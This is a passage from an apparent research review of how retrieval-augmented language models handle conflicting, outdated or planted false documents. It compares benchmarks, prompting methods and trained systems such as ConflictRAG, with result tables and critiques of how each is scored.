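It isn't obvious how a debate can expose a false date. If one document says a man was born in 1963 and another says 1998, the agents need some other reason to prefer 1963. They might notice that he was already famous in the 1980s, or remember the right year. A small model has fewer such facts in its weights, so the method may work less well for it. A debate would also be slow on a phone, because three rounds with five or six documents take about 20 calls to the model.

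Repetition made false answers harder to reject. In a test with 200 questions, Wang and colleagues started with one document for each of two right answers, then added up to three documents supporting the same false answer. The score for a single prompt fell by 46% as the number of false documents increased. The debate's score also fell but stayed higher than the single prompt's. A gate like MiniCheck wouldn't have helped, because the planted documents support the false answer.

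### The response that each kind of conflict calls for

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used real search results instead of planted errors. They collected 458 questions with about nine web pages each, and trained annotators decided whether the pages disagreed and why. The researchers defined an expected response for each kind of conflict.

| Kind of conflict | Example | Expected response | Questions |
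|---|---|---|---|
| None | When did the Titanic set sail? | A direct answer without hedging | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | One answer that combines the parts | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | A neutral summary of the different views | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | The latest figure | 62 |
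| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The right answer, ignoring the unreliable page | 5 |

The third category covers disputes about values, such as whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, as well as disputes about evidence.

A language model judged whether each response had the expected form, and its judgments matched those of people on 89 of 100 examples. The next table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, in reasoning mode.

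| Kind of conflict | Ordinary prompt (%) | Model first identifies the kind of conflict (%) | Prompt states the kind of conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |

With an ordinary prompt, the model handled about a third of the real disputes properly. Its usual mistake was to give only one view, or to give several but strongly favour one. When it had to identify the kind of conflict first, it handled twice as many disputes properly but did slightly worse on questions without a conflict.

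A support gate would have missed most of these failures. Across all the questions, the search results supported 96.2% of the factual sentences that Gemini wrote with the ordinary prompt.

Another weakness is that the scoring rewards neutral summaries, so it could penalise a response for favouring the side that the evidence supports. Cattan and colleagues tested no small models. The smallest model tested whose size is published, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, gave the expected kind of response 59.4% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 87.6% when the prompt stated the kind of conflict between the sources.

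### Real pages about settled claims

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on real web pages that disagreed about claims fact-checkers had already settled. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit France's national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The search returned a BBC page that contradicted the claim and an Iranian news agency's page that supported it.

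The researchers began with 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had rated clearly true or false, turned each into a yes-or-no question and saved the top ten Google results for it. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. The models read the five most relevant passages for each question and had to reach the same verdict as the fact-checkers.

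Accuracy is a poor measure here because the right answer is "No" for 486 of the 611 claims. A program that always answered "No" would be 79.5% accurate, better than most of the systems. Ge and colleagues also report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the "Yes" and "No" claims, which would be only 44.3% for that program. The table gives macro-F1 on the 611 claims. The table's source descriptions and credibility ratings come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets.

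| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion (%) | Mistral, 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over the passages | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| Direct answer | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Direct answer, with a description of each source | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| Explanation before the answer | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| The same, with a description of each source | 68.3 | 73.9 |
| Direct answer, after removing low-rated sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
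| Direct answer, after ranking passages partly by credibility | 62.8 | 67.8 |

Describing the sources in the prompt changed macro-F1 by −0.2 to 2.4 points when the rest of the prompt stayed similar. The paper's text reports a 10-point gain for Llama, but its table shows no gain that large over a direct answer or an explanation. Ranking passages partly by credibility made the results worse, probably because a reputable page can be irrelevant to the question.

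People found the task hard as well. Four language-technology researchers judged a sample of the claims and got about half right, whether or not they had information about the sources. They often answered "unsure".

### Asking for balance

A designer could tell the model to acknowledge disagreements. Liu and colleagues tried this with 100 contested questions for which a web search had found pages on both sides. For each question, they asked a model to write a three-paragraph report on the main subject from those pages. One prompt didn't mention conflicts, another asked the model to be cautious and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules for hedging and attribution.

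The table shows the share of claims in the reports that had pages both for and against them, where lower is better.

| Model | No request (%) | Brief request (%) | Detailed rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 53.9 | 52.0 | 55.8 |

Asking for balance made little difference, and the detailed rules made Qwen's score worse. This seems to contradict the large improvement Cattan and colleagues got by having Gemini identify the kind of conflict first.

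The difference may come from the scoring. Cattan and colleagues judged whole responses, while Liu and colleagues split each report into single claims. If a report gives the ministry's estimate of job losses in one sentence and the university's in the next, a reader would see both sides, but each sentence could still count as a contested claim. Liu and colleagues suggest this may explain the poor results with detailed rules. Their metric may therefore penalise the attributed statements that a gate can check most easily.

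Their labels were also less reliable on real disputes. In a separate test of conflict detection, the metric wrongly flagged 16% of the unconflicted claims from this collection as conflicted, but none of those from two other collections.

Conflict labels were more useful when a question had a right answer. Liu and colleagues had models use search results to choose between two answers to TruthfulQA questions. They then told the models which claims in their responses had conflicting evidence and let them answer again. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.0%. A prompt that asked for careful use of the evidence, without the labels, raised it to 83.9%.

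### Systems trained to handle conflicts

Three recent projects trained all or part of a system to handle conflicts. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, fine-tuned models to write out their assessment of the documents before answering. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, trained a small add-on that helps a model choose between its memory and a retrieved passage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, trained a separate classifier to detect conflicts between passages.

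| Project | Conflicts it resolves | Conflicts it reports | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Outdated information and misinformation | Differences of opinion or research findings | 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Ye and colleagues | Memory against retrieved text | None | Mostly 8 billion parameters |
| *ConflictRAG* | Factual contradictions, old against new information, and memory against retrieved text | Differences of opinion | GPT-4o-mini |

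Mishra and colleagues used 862 examples to train a model to write out an assessment of its sources before answering. The model first labels every document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one or irrelevant. It then names the kind of conflict, using the five categories from Cattan and colleagues. Finally, it answers with citations, or declines if the evidence is insufficient. For the growth rate, it might mark both press releases as relevant, identify the older one as outdated and answer 5.7%. Conflict alone is not a reason to decline. *Regime Boundary Alignment* uses the same rule.

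The test set has 736 other questions. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, first with a detailed prompt of about 2,000 words and then with a short one of 40 words.

| Measure | Detailed prompt, before training (%) | Detailed prompt, after (%) | Short prompt, before training (%) | Short prompt, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for declining when it should | 25.5 | 92.6 | 1.5 | 93.4 |
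| Response suits the kind of conflict | 72.1 | 80.5 | 74.3 | 79.5 |
| Claims both supported and cited | 70.5 | 85.2 | 7.4 | 85.7 |
| Adopts the right answer, where there is one | 63.4 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

The largest gain by far was in declining to answer. But the 128 questions that called for declining had documents that couldn't support any answer, so this result is about missing evidence rather than disagreement. Models improved much less at handling conflicts, by about 5 points on average across four models and these two prompts. This improvement is also less certain, because the automatic judges agreed only moderately with people on this measure (a kappa of 0.41). Across all the models and prompts, training didn't consistently help models adopt the right answer.

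Writing out the assessments seems to have helped, since models trained on the same examples without the assessments did worse on every measure with the short prompt. However, the assessments make outputs about ten times longer than the answers alone, which would slow a small model on a phone.

Prompts that work for larger models can also hurt the untrained models. When Mishra and colleagues told the untrained models the correct kind of conflict, the share of claims that were both supported and cited fell by 23.8 points on average. When Cattan and colleagues gave larger models the same information, the responses improved greatly and support changed little.

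To help a model choose between its memory and a retrieved passage, Ye and colleagues compute three numbers for each question: how closely the passage matches the topic, how consistent its facts are with the input, and how well the model could answer without it. A small network turns these numbers into extra input for the model, whose weights stay the same.

The tests paired questions with passages that were right, irrelevant or contradictory. The rate at which Llama 3 8B filled a gap in its knowledge from a good passage rose from 42.4% to 69.2%. The results for misleading passages are hard to interpret. According to the abstract, the rate at which they overrode the model's right answers fell by 29.3 points. In the table, that rate rises from 19.5% to 61.9%, although lower rates are labeled as better. The label is probably backwards, because the table also marks the highest rates as the best.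 Even so, no comparison with the plain prompt in that table gives 29.3 points.

This method could lead a model to disregard facts from an external store. When the model's estimate of its ability to answer without the passage was above 0.7, it switched to the passage's answer only 4% of the time, compared with about 42% when the estimate was below 0.3. A model whose own answer was 5.6%, with a high estimate, would probably keep that answer after the database returned 5.7%.

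ConflictRAG uses a small trained classifier to check every pair of passages for conflicts, and calls the language model only when the classifier's confidence is low. It treats each kind of conflict differently. If the conflicting passages come from different times, it gives priority to the latest, and if they express different opinions, it presents them all with their sources.

For factual contradictions, a language model scores each passage for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. The weight of each criterion depends on how much the scores vary:

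$$E_j = -\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_{ij}\ln p_{ij} \qquad w_j = \frac{1-E_j}{\sum_k (1-E_k)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of passages, $p_{ij}$ is passage $i$'s share of the total score for criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Suppose two passages both score 0.9 for authority, one scores 0.9 for recency and the other 0.3, and they are equal on everything else. Authority then gets a weight of 0 and recency a weight of 1, so the newer passage ranks higher.

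That would be the right result for the growth rate. But the formula measures how much the passages differ on a criterion, not how well the criterion predicts the truth. If two estimates of job losses differed only in specificity, the more specific one would rank higher, even if its extra detail came from poor data.

The researchers tested ConflictRAG on questions from Natural Questions into which GPT-4o had inserted conflicts. GPT-4o also judged the answers, and rated ConflictRAG correct on 73.8% of factual conflicts, 72.1% of conflicts between old and new information and 60.4% of differences of opinion. Without the step that identifies the kind of conflict, the system treated every conflict as factual, and overall correctness fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. Only 150 of the 375 inserted conflicts were factual, so this was the wrong treatment for most of them.

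### What persuades a model

In 2024, Wan and colleagues found that when pages conflicted, models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that people associate with credibility, such as scientific references. They also built the collection of contested questions that Liu and colleagues later used.

Ge and colleagues later found signs of a similar weakness when they examined 50 wrong answers from Llama 3.1. Asked whether climate change had made hurricanes more frequent, the model gave the answer from the page that shared more keywords with the question. In other cases, it gave the answer from three unreliable pages instead of the one from a single authoritative page. They don't report how common each kind of mistake was.

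Repetition also affects larger models. In another test by Wang, Prasad and colleagues, all the documents were accurate, but more of them supported one of two right answers than the other. The score for a single prompt fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, because the model tended to leave out the answer with less support. Liu and colleagues describe a model that first answered, correctly, that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum. It changed its answer after several seemingly authoritative pages claimed that chewing gum was illegal to chew as well.

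The same could happen if a store holds several news reports of one estimate. A designer could remove these repeats or group them under their original source before the model reads them.

Models can judge credibility reasonably well when asked. In *ConflictRAG*, a language model asked to choose the best source for a factual conflict picked the same one as people 78.3% of the time, compared with 53.4% for a random choice. The scoring formula raised agreement to 82.7%. It may be harder to get models to use such judgements when they answer. When Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b assess the trustworthiness of its documents before answering again, its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%.

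### Far fewer tests on real disputes

Most of these tests use questions that have a right answer. The table counts only questions where documents conflict with each other. It excludes questions that are merely ambiguous and those where a document conflicts with the model's memory.

| Source of the conflict | Test questions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers planted it | RAMDocs, FaithEval and the conflicts inserted for ConflictRAG | 1,875 |
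| Sources disagree, but there is a right answer | The fact-checked claims, and the outdated information and misinformation in the sets by Cattan's and Mishra's teams | 873 |
| Sources disagree about opinions or research findings | The disputes in those two sets, and the 100 subjects for reports | 324 |

These totals are approximate. Some RAMDocs questions have no planted error, 100 of the inserted conflicts concern opinions, and Mishra and colleagues selected some of their examples by hand. The 324 disputes may also include duplicates, because Cattan's and Liu's teams both drew on Wan's collection.

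Planted errors are useful because the researchers know which document is false. But a system can do well on them by learning to pick out the document that disagrees with the others, which is the wrong approach to a real dispute. Testing only on planted errors could easily lead someone to choose a system that suppresses minority views.

There is even less evidence on how models of up to 8 billion parameters handle real disputes. Among these studies, only Mishra and colleagues tested models this small on real disputes. They used 109 questions and no external gate, so none of the studies tests the full combination of a small model, an external store and a gate. Mishra's trained models would be a good starting point for such a test. A researcher could add a support gate, remove the sentences it rejects, and check whether the remaining text still presents both sides.
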